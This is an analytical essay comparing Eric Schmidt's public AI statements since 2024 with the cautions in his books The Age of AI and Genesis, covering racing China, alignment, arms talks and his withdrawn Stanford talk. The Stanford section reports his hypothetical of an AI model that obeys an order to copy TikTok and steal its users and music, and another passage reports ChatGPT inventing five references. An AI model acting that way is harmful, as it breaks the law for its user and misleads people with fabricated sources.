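# Eric Schmidt's public statements on AI since 2024, compared with the cautions in his books

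## Eric Schmidt, his two AI books and the statements in question

Eric Schmidt (born 1955) is an American software engineer and businessman who led Google as chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He has since advised the US government on artificial intelligence and co-written two books about it, *The Age of AI* (2021) and *Genesis* (2024). In both, he and his co-authors expect great benefits from the technology and warn of serious dangers. In 2024 and 2025 he said in public that climate targets were no reason to constrain AI, and that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did. These statements appear to conflict with the warnings in his books. Whether they do depends partly on the order in which he made the statements and wrote the books, and partly on what counts as a conflict.

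Schmidt spent 14 years at the computer maker Sun Microsystems and then headed the software company Novell before joining Google. He was Google's chairman until 2015 and executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, from 2015 to 2018, and then advised Alphabet on technology until 2020, according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 to unveil new book on AI with campus event* (2024).

His government work overlapped with the last of these posts. From 2016 to 2020 he led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that Congress set up in 2018 to recommend how the country should develop AI for its defence. The commission closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank on technology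 and security, which he chairs and funds. *Eric Schmidt*, a profile from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes SCSP's purpose as strengthening America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technology. He also has money in the field through Bolt Data & Energy, a developer of power plants and data centres in West Texas that he co-founded in 2025, as Blum reported in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (2026).

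### The co-authors

Schmidt wrote both books with Henry Kissinger, the historian and diplomat who served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. The two met at a conference, and in 2008 Schmidt invited Kissinger to Google. In SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a podcast from late 2024, Schmidt says that during the visit Kissinger told the whole company Google was a threat to civilization, and that the staff loved it.

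Kissinger and Schmidt wrote *The Age of AI* with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book appeared a year before ChatGPT, and Schmidt says that *Genesis* began as an attempt to update it. Craig Mundie replaced Huttenlocher for *Genesis*. Mundie worked at Microsoft from 1992 to 2014 and left as its chief research and strategy officer, according to the publisher's announcement (Little, Brown, *GENESIS*, 2024). The title page of *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) also credits Eleanor Runde.

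The warnings in *Genesis*, which Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Mundie, may be mainly Kissinger's. The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, hears the two technologists in the hopeful passages and Kissinger in the recurring warnings, as he writes in the foreword, which also opens the Czech edition (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2025). Schmidt described Kissinger as the leader in writing and editing the book in a talk at the Nixon Library, according to *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (Losey, 2025), an admiring review by a lawyer.

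It is still reasonable to attribute the book's views to Schmidt, because he put his name to the whole text, had months after Kissinger's death to change it, and then spent a winter promoting it. However, he and Mundie wrote in their memorial note that they wanted to preserve Kissinger's thinking and tone of voice, so they may have left in sentences that neither would have written alone.

### When the authors finished *Genesis*

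Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, aged 100, almost a year before the book came out. According to Losey, Schmidt said that Kissinger completed the last chapter in the week before his death. The Washington Times (2024), which had an advance copy, reported that Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript afterwards, at Kissinger's dying request. Both accounts can be true if Kissinger left a full draft of his own part and Schmidt and Mundie did the rest.

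It is less clear how long that work took, but the argument was probably in place by July 2024. Ferguson signed the foreword in Oxford that month, and it contains long quotations from the book, including its conclusion, so a nearly final text must have existed by then. Some of the wording may be later, since editors can alter sentences until a book goes to press. Little, Brown announced the book on 14 August 2024 and put it on sale on 19 November.

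Two of the statements at issue, the Stanford talk and the remark on climate targets, therefore came before *Genesis* was published. Schmidt could not have been going back on the book's advice, because he had not yet given it to the public. But he had already settled what the book would say by October 2024, when he made the climate remark. If the remark and the book disagree, he held both positions at about the same time, and a later change of mind cannot explain the difference. *The Age of AI* came out in 2021, before all the statements below.

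### The statements in order of date

- **August 2024.** A recording of a talk by Schmidt to students at Stanford University, on AI and the companies that build it, disappeared from public view soon after its release.
- **1 October 2024.** At SCSP's AI+Energy Summit he said that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain it. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, recorded the date and the words.
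- **19 November 2024.** *Genesis* appeared.
- **5 December 2024.** Asked whether AI was moving too fast and needed to slow down, he answered "No, no", in The Don Lemon Show's *Eric Schmidt on the Future of A.I., Journalism, & Reparations* (2024).
- **13 December 2024.** In a television interview, PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), he said that the West had to win the contest with China and that Western democracies were not ready for what was coming.
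- **March 2025.** With Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he published a proposal to deter any state from a bid for AI dominance. They called the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: rivals would sabotage such a bid, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from making one.
- **9 April 2025.** He testified on energy, computing and regulation before the Energy and Commerce Committee of the House of Representatives.
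- **21 September 2026.** Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), an article on a Bosnian news site, carried his answer to what people should do once AI systems grow too advanced for them to understand: unplug them. The date is that of the article, and the remark may be older.
- **22 October 2026.** At the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco he said that China was not America's enemy and called for dialogue and cooperation. The report is China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), from a newspaper that the Chinese state owns.

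Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the April hearing where Schmidt testified, said in *Opening Statement* (Guthrie, 2025) that the hearing grew out of a presentation of *Genesis* that Schmidt gave at the Library of Congress. Guthrie had left the presentation thinking that the entire Congress needed to hear it.

### The terms Schmidt uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks. On The Don Lemon Show, Schmidt described it as the kind of intelligence that humans have, which is flexible, creative and able to learn. There is no agreed test for AGI, so well-informed people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

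Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. On PBS, Schmidt described it as a system "smarter than any human in the world", which he expected "probably within the next decade". He does not always name the same goal. He told the SCSP audience about a race with China for dominance in AGI, but on PBS the prize was superintelligence, which would be much more valuable to win and much more dangerous to lose control of.

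Recursive self-improvement links the two. In this process, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so each gain speeds the next. Schmidt described the steps on the SCSP podcast. Programming and mathematics come first, because a machine can check for itself whether code runs or a proof holds. A system can therefore try, test and correct itself many times without a person marking the answers. Once it programs well enough, a company can put it to work on AI itself. Schmidt imagined a firm with 1,000 human AI programmers adding a million artificial ones, and asked how steep the curve of progress would then become, but gave no figure. A thousandfold increase in staff would not necessarily bring a thousandfold increase in speed, since all those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

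His case for haste rests on this mechanism. Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months in two countries, and that one is six months behind the other. When the leader's capability is 2, the follower's is 1. Six months later they are at 4 and 2, then 8 and 4, so the gap in capability keeps growing even though the delay stays the same. Whether the gap matters depends on what the leader can do with it before the follower reaches the same level. Schmidt told the SCSP audience that he thought the winner would have "a monopoly on innovation" for some amount of time. On PBS he was more careful, attributing the idea of a monopoly lasting decades to "people who believe" it and adding, "We just don't know."

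All of this depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is produced or used, and is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour is an amount of energy, equal to what one gigawatt delivers in 1,000 hours. A data centre that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Forecasts of how many power stations a country must build are usually in gigawatts, while figures for what its data centres consume are usually in terawatt-hours, and it is easy to compare the two by mistake.

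### What would count as a contradiction

A public statement can contradict a book's advice, fit it, stress one half of it to a particular audience, or concern something the book does not cover.

In the strict sense, two claims of fact are inconsistent only when they cannot both be true, and two pieces of advice only when nobody could follow both in the same circumstances. Schmidt's estimates of China's position are a clear example, though the conflict is between two of his statements and involves neither book. In late 2024 he told the SCSP audience that the Chinese were "now six months behind". In October 2026, according to China Daily, he said that a year or two earlier the gap had been one or two years, and that it had since narrowed to about six months. If the newspaper reported him accurately, he has given two different figures for roughly the same time, and at least one of them is wrong.

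Contradictions between pieces of advice are harder to establish, because advice usually comes with conditions. According to The Washington Times, *Genesis* expresses a preference that no AI surpassing human intellect emerge unless its makers have properly aligned it with humanity, so that its goals agree with human ones. A few weeks after the book was published, Schmidt rejected a slowdown. Someone can hold both views if they believe that work on alignment can keep up with work on capability, but not if they believe that it can't. A critic who wants to charge Schmidt with inconsistency therefore has to show that he believes alignment work can't keep up.

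The comparison also depends on the kind of caution. Restraint on pace means slowing or delaying more capable AI. Restraint on use means limiting what AI may do or decide, for example with weapons. Restraint between rivals means that competing states talk, agree on limits and avoid bids for dominance. A call to build faster conflicts with restraint on pace but may not conflict with restraint on use.

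Where Schmidt's statements match his books, the match needs little explanation. Axios (2024) reported that in a video released with *Genesis*, Schmidt warned that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human. He repeated the image on PBS and tied it to the book's defence of human dignity.

Selective emphasis is harder to judge. On 4 March 2025 Schmidt spoke about *Genesis* at the Nixon Library. The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), which describes the visit, focuses on Kissinger's wish for peace and his attempt, at the age of 100, to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI arms. After the Library of Congress presentation of the same book, Guthrie summed up Schmidt's message as "the U.S. versus China". That is a listener's summary, and Schmidt may well have mentioned diplomacy too. If he left it out, he told legislators only half of what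 he thinks, and one could reasonably complain that they made policy on an incomplete picture. That would be a complaint about his candour, and it would not show that the two halves are incompatible.

A later statement can't contradict a book on a subject the book doesn't cover. For example, an author who recommends arms talks and never mentions power stations can recommend power stations later without contradiction. Readers may still feel that the new advice goes against the spirit of the old, and sometimes they will be right, but they have to say what that spirit was and show where it appears in the text.

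Even a strict contradiction would not show that Schmidt acted in bad faith, since people change their minds when the facts change. On PBS he said that a year and a half earlier he had been convinced that China was about two years behind, and that "unfortunately, I was wrong". Advice based on a comfortable lead could reasonably change when the lead shrank. That defence is much harder to make for his October 2024 climate remark, which came after the *Genesis* text had taken shape and before the book went on sale.

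## What The Age of AI and Genesis advise

Neither *The Age of AI* nor *Genesis* advises slowing AI development as a whole. Most of their warnings concern what people allow AI to do and how rival states behave while they build it. One piece of advice in *Genesis* could hold back more capable AI for a long time, but it applies only to AI that surpasses human intellect and is not properly aligned with humanity.

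### Restraint on pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had not asked for a delay when they responded to ChatGPT a month earlier in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023). They did expect commercial motives to outweigh long-range thinking for the foreseeable future, and they feared that machines used in government might end up controlling people. But they thought ChatGPT had shown that the technology could no longer be contained, and they wanted to speed up human thinking, particularly in philosophy, so that it could keep up with the machines.

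They had taken the same position in 2021, when *The Age of AI* came out. In a Wall Street Journal essay from that time, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, they argued that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason. They recommended shaping the technology with human values and proposed a government-run US commission of thinkers from many fields. MIT News, in its summary of the essay, quotes the sentence "The advancement of AI is inevitable", a view that favours steering AI over trying to stop it.

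*Genesis* rests on a similar assumption. In the Spectator review *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, Reiss (2025) writes that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie accept that research will not stop, because too much money, ego and power are at stake.

The main exception, reported by The Washington Times, is that the authors prefer alignment to come before superhuman AI. Taken literally, this would severely limit the pace of development. Researchers do not yet know how to confirm that a system more intelligent than they are shares their goals, so a company that followed the advice might have to stop just before building the most valuable product in its history. But a preference is weaker than a rule, which would need someone to test the system and someone with the power to stop a company whose system failed.

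The three also favour a selective approach. In the chapter on security, in a passage that Losey quotes, they ask how people can "accelerate only desirable pathways for AI while delaying the undesirable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the book mentions, calls this differential technological development. A government might, for example, speed up AI that repairs security holes in software and delay AI that designs viruses. But one general-purpose model may be able to do both, in which case the only choice is when to have it.

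The argument around that question leans towards having AI sooner. The authors expect new threats to survival to multiply, and they argue that the traditional ways of dealing with them require people to perform perfectly. They therefore think it would be best to have AI working before those threats arrive. They admit that giving AI early responsibility for the species is risky, but they think relying on flawless human performance may be even riskier. They also believe that, in defence and diplomacy, only AI can successfully manage some of the risks of AI.

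In November 2024, Foreign Affairs published *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* under the names of Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie. The essay warns that leaders under pressure might "prematurely accelerate the deployment of AI as deterrence against external disruption". This warning is about putting AI into service too early, so a country could heed it and still build more capable systems as fast as it could.

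### The race and the danger of losing it

The pressure on those leaders comes from a security dilemma. When one state tries to protect itself, its rivals feel less safe and respond in kind, which leaves everyone less secure. The Foreign Affairs essay applies this idea to superintelligence. Whoever obtains it first may want to stop anyone else from doing so, and will assume that the other side is thinking the same. The holder could act without starting a war, by using AI to sabotage a rival's programme, much as the Stuxnet computer worm, uncovered in 2010, is thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

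*Genesis* warns that secrecy will make the AI race more dangerous. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out that the Americans were building an atomic bomb because they and the British had suddenly stopped publishing papers on fission. The book predicts that AI developers will also become secretive, and may publish misleading research as well. Governments will then have little idea how they compare with their rivals, so they will assume the worst and put speed and secrecy ahead of safety, fearing that "there is no such thing as second place".

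Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie present this as a danger, but they call the wish to win the AI race partly understandable and say that governments could not be blamed for acting out of paranoia. They write that people who faced a state with far better AI "could struggle to survive, much less compete". In Reiss's starker version, states will speed ahead for fear that second place could mean perpetual servitude.

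*Genesis* offers support for both winning the AI race and ending it. Guthrie's "U.S. versus China" reading has some basis in the text, but two parts of the book's argument make winning look less attractive than that reading suggests.

*Genesis* lists six possible outcomes, which Ferguson reproduces in his foreword. In the first, so many actors are racing that humanity loses control of the process. In the second, one actor wins and rules without the checks that used to guarantee everyone else a minimum of security. The book does not exempt any country from this second danger, because it comes from the absence of checks on the winner. It therefore applies to an American winner too, though an American reader may, with good reason, trust one more than a Chinese winner.

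They also doubt that anyone can know who is ahead. Progress in AI is uneven, they write in Foreign Affairs, and a lead in one capability may be little evidence of a lead in another. A sudden breakthrough could also reverse everyone's position, so an advantage "as ordinarily calculated may be illusory". Schmidt's case for haste depends on a lead of some months, which is a poor basis for policy if nobody can measure it. But a government that can't tell whether it is winning may race harder, as the authors expect.

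The conclusion of *Genesis* says this may end with the fearful slowing their own development and sabotaging that of others, while the confident hide their abilities and speed up in secret. The book recommends neither course and says humanity is not certain to survive the resulting crises. Sabotage is also central to the deterrence proposal that Schmidt co-wrote a few months later.

### Restraint between rivals

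*The Age of AI* gives the most specific advice to rival states. In its chapter on security, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher say the leaders of hostile countries should speak regularly about the kinds of war they do not wish to fight, as American and Soviet leaders did during the Cold War. The main AI powers should define their own limits on military AI and compare them with their rivals' limits. Nuclear states should check that their command and early-warning systems are safe from interference, and countries should agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis. The three also want the powers to consider how to limit the spread of military AI, possibly through a non-proliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force.

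The main reason for this advice is speed. Crises between nuclear powers have so far left leaders hours or days to consult, bluff and back down. If each side's machines react to the other's within seconds, a small incident may become a war before anyone has decided to fight one. Newsweek printed an excerpt on this subject, *Machines Don't Blink* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021), with a subtitle about the perils of military brinkmanship. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* relates the book's concern to the outbreak of the First World War, when a minor event tested a balance of power that nobody was sure of.

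Reviewers disagreed about how conciliatory the book was. Glenn's *Book Review* (2023), written for the US Army War College, lists the need for international agreements among the book's main themes. Gizmodo saw a world-conquering American exceptionalism in it, and pointed out that the government commission Schmidt chaired had wanted the United States to resist calls for a global ban on AI weapons. Both readings are partly right. The book advises America to keep its military strength rather than disarm, and to talk to its rivals about how each side will use its own, which was roughly Kissinger's approach to nuclear weapons.

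*Genesis* goes further in the institutions it considers. According to Reiss, it proposes a body above the level of states that would license the facilities where companies produce AI, refine their datasets and regulate their operations. If such a body could refuse a licence, it could also slow AI development, though the book presents it as a way for states to cooperate. *Genesis* also proposes that the United States and China draw up a protocol for managing the dangers of AI together.

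Reiss finds these ideas interesting but doesn't expect much from them. A licensing body would have to decide whether to share the benefits of AI with governments that want it for suppressing dissent, and it would need some way to punish members that cheated. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, other countries might not accept a subordinate position forever. The 2024 talks had been unproductive, apart from a November agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that a human must always be in the nuclear chain of command. *Genesis* also expresses little confidence, saying that a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort" and that humanity has a decade at most to get things right.

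*Genesis* also suggests, perhaps because treaties look so difficult, that AI might keep the peace by itself. It expects several superior intelligences in different parts of the world rather than one supreme AI, and suggests that they could hold one another in check better than human statesmen have. It adds that people may come to trust a machine's impartiality, just as a couple in a bitter divorce see the need for a mediator.

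The comparison with divorce mediation is poor because a divorcing couple can choose a mediator whom neither employs, while each state would build its own AI or buy it from a friendly company. The AIs would be impartial only if someone had made them so, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Even if the idea works, it is not a reason for restraint in building AI, since the balance requires several very capable systems.

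### Restraint on use

*The Age of AI* distinguishes AI-enabled weapons, which help people fight more precisely and more lethally but leave a person to decide whom to attack, from AI weapons, which make lethal decisions on their own. The United States had said that it aimed to restrict itself to AI-enabled weapons, and the book calls this distinction wise. It calls for people to keep oversight of lethal force and the ability to override a machine. It also acknowledges that the distinction may not hold, because a system that keeps learning can acquire abilities that nobody intended when it was approved.

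The Foreign Affairs essay gives a further argument for human control. Wars have usually ended when one side found the pain intolerable, and people who know their own weaknesses sometimes hold back. A machine feels no pain and doesn't know its own weaknesses, so it is unclear what would make it stop. The essay compares it to a chess program that has never learned how the game ends and plays on to the last pawn. It concludes that AI may make decisions about war more objective, but that the responsible use of force still needs human judgement.

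The essay also describes some hopeful possibilities. Very precise weapons might do exactly what their users intend and no more, and armies might aim at data centres instead of people, which would make war less deadly. In *Book review* (2024), the blogger Bayesian Investor singles out a similar point as clear and new in a book they otherwise found vague: enemies may stop targeting people who no longer matter to the outcome of a war.

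Outside war, the main concern is that people will stop thinking for themselves. "Humans will have to learn new restraint," Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2023. They meant restraint in how people question an AI and how far they trust its answers, not a call to slow down. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views of technology, it gave one real title with the wrong date and made up five convincing ones. They wanted AI systems to convey the limits of their knowledge, and limits on use that varied with the type of technology and the setting. They also wanted society to decide which questions to reserve for human thought. They preferred strong cultural norms to legal enforcement as a way to keep people from relying on machines to settle what is true.

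*Genesis* also warns that a great many people could become passive consumers of what AI produces, and insists that humans "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice". This is hard to reconcile with its support for letting AI manage some of its own risks in defence and diplomacy. The two positions are compatible if people decide what to delegate and can take it back later. But Schmidt and his co-authors doubt that taking it back would be easy. They write in *Foreign Affairs* that once machines have solved problems that people could not, it may be difficult to admit that we have handed over too much power.

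On security, *Genesis* permits more delegation to AI than *The Age of AI* does, so anyone who argues that Schmidt has abandoned his advice on human control needs to specify which book.

### Aligning machines with human values

The longest argument in *Genesis* about making AI safe begins with the question "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" People could try to keep up with machines through brain implants or genetic changes. *Genesis* considers such extreme redesign generally undesirable because it might leave us more limited than before, make us dependent on a foreign intelligence, or split the human race into separate lines, some much more powerful than others. If we can't or won't become more like the machines, the book argues in a passage that Losey quotes, we must make them more like us "while we are able".

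Making machines resemble people requires deciding which people. *Genesis* says, in extracts printed by The Washington Times, that no culture should expect to dictate morality to another. Machines would have to learn different rules for each country, and ideally for each user and situation, within some baseline constraints. Many of these rules are unwritten. *Genesis* uses the Greek word *doxa* for the shared sense of what is shameful or admirable, which people pick up long before they learn any law. According to survival8 (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the chapter, AI might learn such norms by observing human behaviour on a very large scale, as language models learned the patterns of language from text. The result would be layers of guidance, with international agreements at the top and local custom at the bottom.

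Schmidt and his co-authors do not think this kind of learning is enough, because an AI that understands people perfectly well may still not care about them. They reject the plan of training it and then "sitting back and hoping that it respects us". They call on the world's scientists to immediately find technical ways to build safeguards into every AI system. They also want regulators to make sure that training data is inclusive and that training methods are open to public scrutiny.

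Every system needs the safeguards because "a dangerous AI developed anywhere would pose a threat everywhere". Alignment is therefore a problem for diplomats as well as engineers. Each country may teach its machines its own customs, but rivals who trust each other very little would have to agree on a common baseline. *Genesis* calls this agreement on values "the philosophical, diplomatic and legal task of the century" and estimates that humanity has a decade at most. If the technology is ready before the agreement, the book's preference for alignment first would be a reason to wait, but its concern about coming second would be a reason to proceed.

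Bayesian Investor complains that the authors give only weak hints about which considerations matter most, and that it is hard to tell whether they think human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy. The complaint is fair, and it matters for any comparison with Schmidt's speeches, because it is much harder to contradict a book that only lists many dangers than one that ranks them.

### Abundance, climate and energy

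*Genesis* discusses the benefits of AI at length. Its chapter on prosperity says that AI could conceivably provide "a new base-line of human wealth and well-being". Schmidt and his co-authors are less concerned about lost jobs than many writers are, and point out that we already know how people live when they have what they want without working: "We call them the rich and the retired." They expect the change to be jarring, but think that people will eventually work for pleasure and pride. This depends on sharing the wealth, and they suggest dividing what AI models earn into units and distributing them.

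Hachette UK's description of *Genesis* lists climate change first among the enormous crises that AI may help to solve, followed by geopolitical conflict and inequality. When Schmidt presented the book at Harvard on 18 November 2024, he named health care, education and climate change as fields that AI could revolutionise, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024).

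*Genesis* and the Foreign Affairs essay say much less about AI's own effect on the climate. None of the eight chapters of *Genesis* is about energy or climate, and none of the advice on pace, use or rivalry sets a limit on AI's electricity use. The Foreign Affairs essay mentions the power supply as a detail in a forecast about secrecy, in which some executives believe that developers will eventually move to bunkers with supercomputers powered by nuclear reactors.

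A statement by Schmidt that AI will help with the climate therefore agrees with *Genesis*, while a call for more power stations addresses a question the book mostly leaves open. The book's hopes for abundance may even support building quickly, because delay would postpone the benefits.

### How much of the advice is Schmidt's

Although Schmidt signed all of these texts, he may not have given each recommendation the same weight as his co-authors did.

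Ferguson's division of *Genesis* into hopeful technologists and a worried statesman has some support in what Kissinger wrote without Schmidt. In 2018 Kissinger warned in The Atlantic that AI would make bigger mistakes than humans do, and make them faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that this sentiment is absent from *The Age of AI*. That goes too far, since the chapter on security is largely about machines that act too fast for people to correct them, but the book's tone is certainly calmer than his article's. In October 2023, while he was working on *Genesis*, Kissinger published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs with the political scientist Graham Allison. Its subtitle called on America and China to work together to avert catastrophe. Schmidt did not sign the essay, so it is not evidence of his views.

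Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, similarly distinguishes Kissinger's view in *Genesis* from that of Schmidt and Mundie. In his reading, Kissinger hopes for a world order based on rules, like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, while Schmidt and Mundie caution that AI moves too fast for such agreements to work easily. Coleman infers these individual views from a jointly written text and may be wrong. If he is right, Schmidt already had doubts about arms control for AI before the book came out, so scepticism in a later speech would not be a change of mind.

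Losey notices that the authors write "we believe" when they take a position, and he infers that they discussed those points at length. In several passages he quotes about relying on AI, they say they believe that there will be several superior intelligences, that only AI can manage some of its own risks, and that it could make everyone better off. These views are probably as much Schmidt's as his co-authors', and so is the preference that superhuman AI be aligned first, which the three also state as their own. It is therefore too simple to attribute the fears to Kissinger and the hopes to Schmidt.

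*Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025), which Schmidt wrote alone for TIME two years after Kissinger's death, is the best evidence of what he takes from *Genesis*. He recalls that he and his two co-authors had felt "fundamentally optimistic" about AI's promise, and adds, "I still do." He credits Kissinger with understanding that powerful creations need vigilant stewardship, but he also argues for caution himself. In his view, rapid progress since the autumn of 2024 has made the risks more urgent, and even well-intentioned users may lose control of their systems. He notes that the nuclear powers agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI. He wants humanity to find technical, institutional or ethical ways to remain in command, but he does not ask anyone to slow down.

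Some readers suspect that the optimism has a commercial motive. Daniel S. Smith, reviewing *Genesis* in a Times of Israel blog, thought the authors' interests might colour it. If so, the warnings are better evidence than the hopes, because Schmidt had less to gain from them. One warning may even run against his interests as a former chief executive of Google. In the Foreign Affairs essay, as in *Genesis*, Schmidt and his co-authors consider a future in which the companies that own AI gain overwhelming economic, military and political power. They point out that governments already promote these companies abroad while trying to protect citizens from them at home, and that this "may prove an untenable contradiction".

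### The cautions in the two books

1. **Human control of lethal force.** People should oversee decisions to kill and be able to override the machines. This is restraint on use, from *The Age of AI*.
2. **Human judgement.** People should decide which questions to keep for themselves, and should not let AI choose for them. This is restraint on use, from the 2023 essay and *Genesis*. *Genesis* makes an exception for some risks in defence and diplomacy.
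3. **Talks between rivals.** Competing powers should discuss limits on military AI, and the United States and China should manage the dangers together. This is restraint between rivals, from both books.
4. **The danger of racing.** Fear of coming second leads governments to put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. This is a warning about rivalry, from *Genesis* and the Foreign Affairs essay.
5. **The danger of a single winner.** A victor without checks would leave everyone else insecure. This is a warning about rivalry, from *Genesis*.
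6. **Alignment first.** AI that surpasses human intellect should preferably not emerge until it is aligned with humanity. This is conditional restraint on pace, from *Genesis*.
7. **Safeguards in every system.** Developers should build protection into all AI and should not rely on machines to respect people of their own accord. This is mainly restraint on use, from *Genesis*.
8. **Corporate power.** The companies that own AI may become too powerful for governments to control. This warning, from *Genesis* and the Foreign Affairs essay, falls outside the three kinds of restraint.

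## The Stanford talk withdrawn in August 2024

Schmidt gave the Stanford talk on 9 April 2024, four months before the public saw it. Brynjolfsson's syllabus, *The AI Awakening* (2024), gives that date, but some reporters got it wrong. Quartz, for example, put the talk in July. Schmidt was the guest in the second session of the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's course on AI and society. The session had the same title as *The Age of AI*, which was optional reading. Students had to read the 2023 essay on ChatGPT that Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Huttenlocher. In April, Schmidt and Mundie may still have been finishing *Genesis*.

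Stanford's School of Engineering posted the video on YouTube on Tuesday 13 August, according to Entrepreneur reporter Shibu. Royle (2024) reported in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt apologizes for remote-work rant against old employer* that it had more than 40,000 views by Wednesday afternoon, when Stanford took it down. Schmidt told The Wall Street Journal that he had asked for the removal, and that he had misspoken about Google's working hours and regretted the error. That is probably why he wanted the video removed, but he did not elaborate.

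Copies of the talk survived, and at least two transcripts are online. The fuller one is uithub's *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I The Age of AI, Eric Schmidt*, a machine transcript with many small errors. Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements* is cleaner but leaves out parts of the talk. The two transcripts closely match in the passages that caused trouble.

### The advice about TikTok

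Schmidt made the TikTok remark to illustrate a technical forecast. He expected that within a year or two, AI models would take in much longer texts at once, carry out tasks as agents, and turn plain instructions into working software, which he called "text to action".

The US government was then trying to ban TikTok. Schmidt proposed that, if it succeeded, each student should tell a language model to copy the app, "steal all the users, steal all the music", and release the result within 30 seconds. If the copy had not gone viral after an hour, the model should try something different. He was arguing that everyone would soon have a programmer who did what they asked. According to Disconnect, he vastly overstated what the tools could do. *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok* (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024) noted that Meta and Alphabet had already spent years trying to duplicate TikTok's feed, with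 mixed success.

Schmidt gave the advice about lawyers later, in reply to a student who said that getting AI to do what people want seemed a partly unsolved problem. He said there would have to be tests of whether a system had succeeded, then returned to his example. He said he had not been arguing that anyone should "illegally steal everybody's music". A Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose product took off, he said, would hire lawyers to "clean the mess up", and if nobody used the product, it would not matter that "you stole all the content". He then asked the audience not to quote him, and Brynjolfsson reminded him that he was on camera.

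This qualification withdraws very little, because although Schmidt denied recommending theft, he assumed in the rest of his answer that the entrepreneur had already taken the content. But PetaPixel's headline, *Ex-Google CEO Says AI Companies Can Steal Content With Impunity* (2024), goes further than he did. When another student asked about The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, he predicted that many such suits would end in agreements like those in the music business, with AI companies paying a fixed share of their revenue for the material they use. He therefore expected the owners to get some money eventually, after the companies had used their work.

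Schmidt was recommending the practice as well as describing how start-ups behave, even if he was partly joking. He introduced the example as something he proposed that "each and every one of you do", and he hoped that all the students would become entrepreneurs. In his defence, he also said that this was "typically how those things are done", and the history supports him. Heath points out in *Eric Schmidt says the quiet part out loud* that YouTube, which Google bought while Schmidt was chief executive, first grew by showing videos it had no rights to. Heath adds that many AI leaders say much the same in private.

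None of the eight cautions mentions copyright. The closest is the call for safeguards in every system (caution 7), and a critic could object that someone who asks developers to build in protection should not tell students to release first and deal with the damage later. This objection is weaker when a company can make up for the damage, for example by paying a songwriter afterwards, than when the damage is catastrophic. Schmidt did not suggest taking the same approach with dangerous models, and in the same answer he said that better tests, including adversarial ones, would keep AI "within a box".

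However, lawyers can't clean up every mess that an ordinary consumer product makes. Earlier in the talk, Schmidt had called the impact of social media "horrific". He later explained that the companies maximise revenue by maximising engagement, and engagement by maximising outrage. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he also said that nobody knew what problems would follow from connecting everyone to the internet. If a product's worst effects appear only once it is popular, an entrepreneur who waits until then to think about them will often be too late.

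The imagined AI's behaviour conflicts more directly with *Genesis*, which calls for machines to learn human laws and customs and to act within them. The model in Schmidt's example obeys an order to steal, and he praises it as a programmer that "actually does what you want". A model with the safeguards that *Genesis* calls for would presumably refuse at least part of the command. It would be unfair to build much on an improvised example, but it shows how easily an AI that obeys its user can break the law.

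### What Schmidt took back

Schmidt apologised for only one claim, that Google had fallen behind in AI because it put work-life balance and working from home above "winning". The claim was weak. Royle pointed out that OpenAI had the same three-day office rule as Google, and that Anthropic's staff could work from home 75% of the time. The Alphabet Workers Union instead blamed understaffing, layoffs and shifting priorities. One Google employee told Heath that the main problem was a decentralised structure dating from Schmidt's own time in charge.

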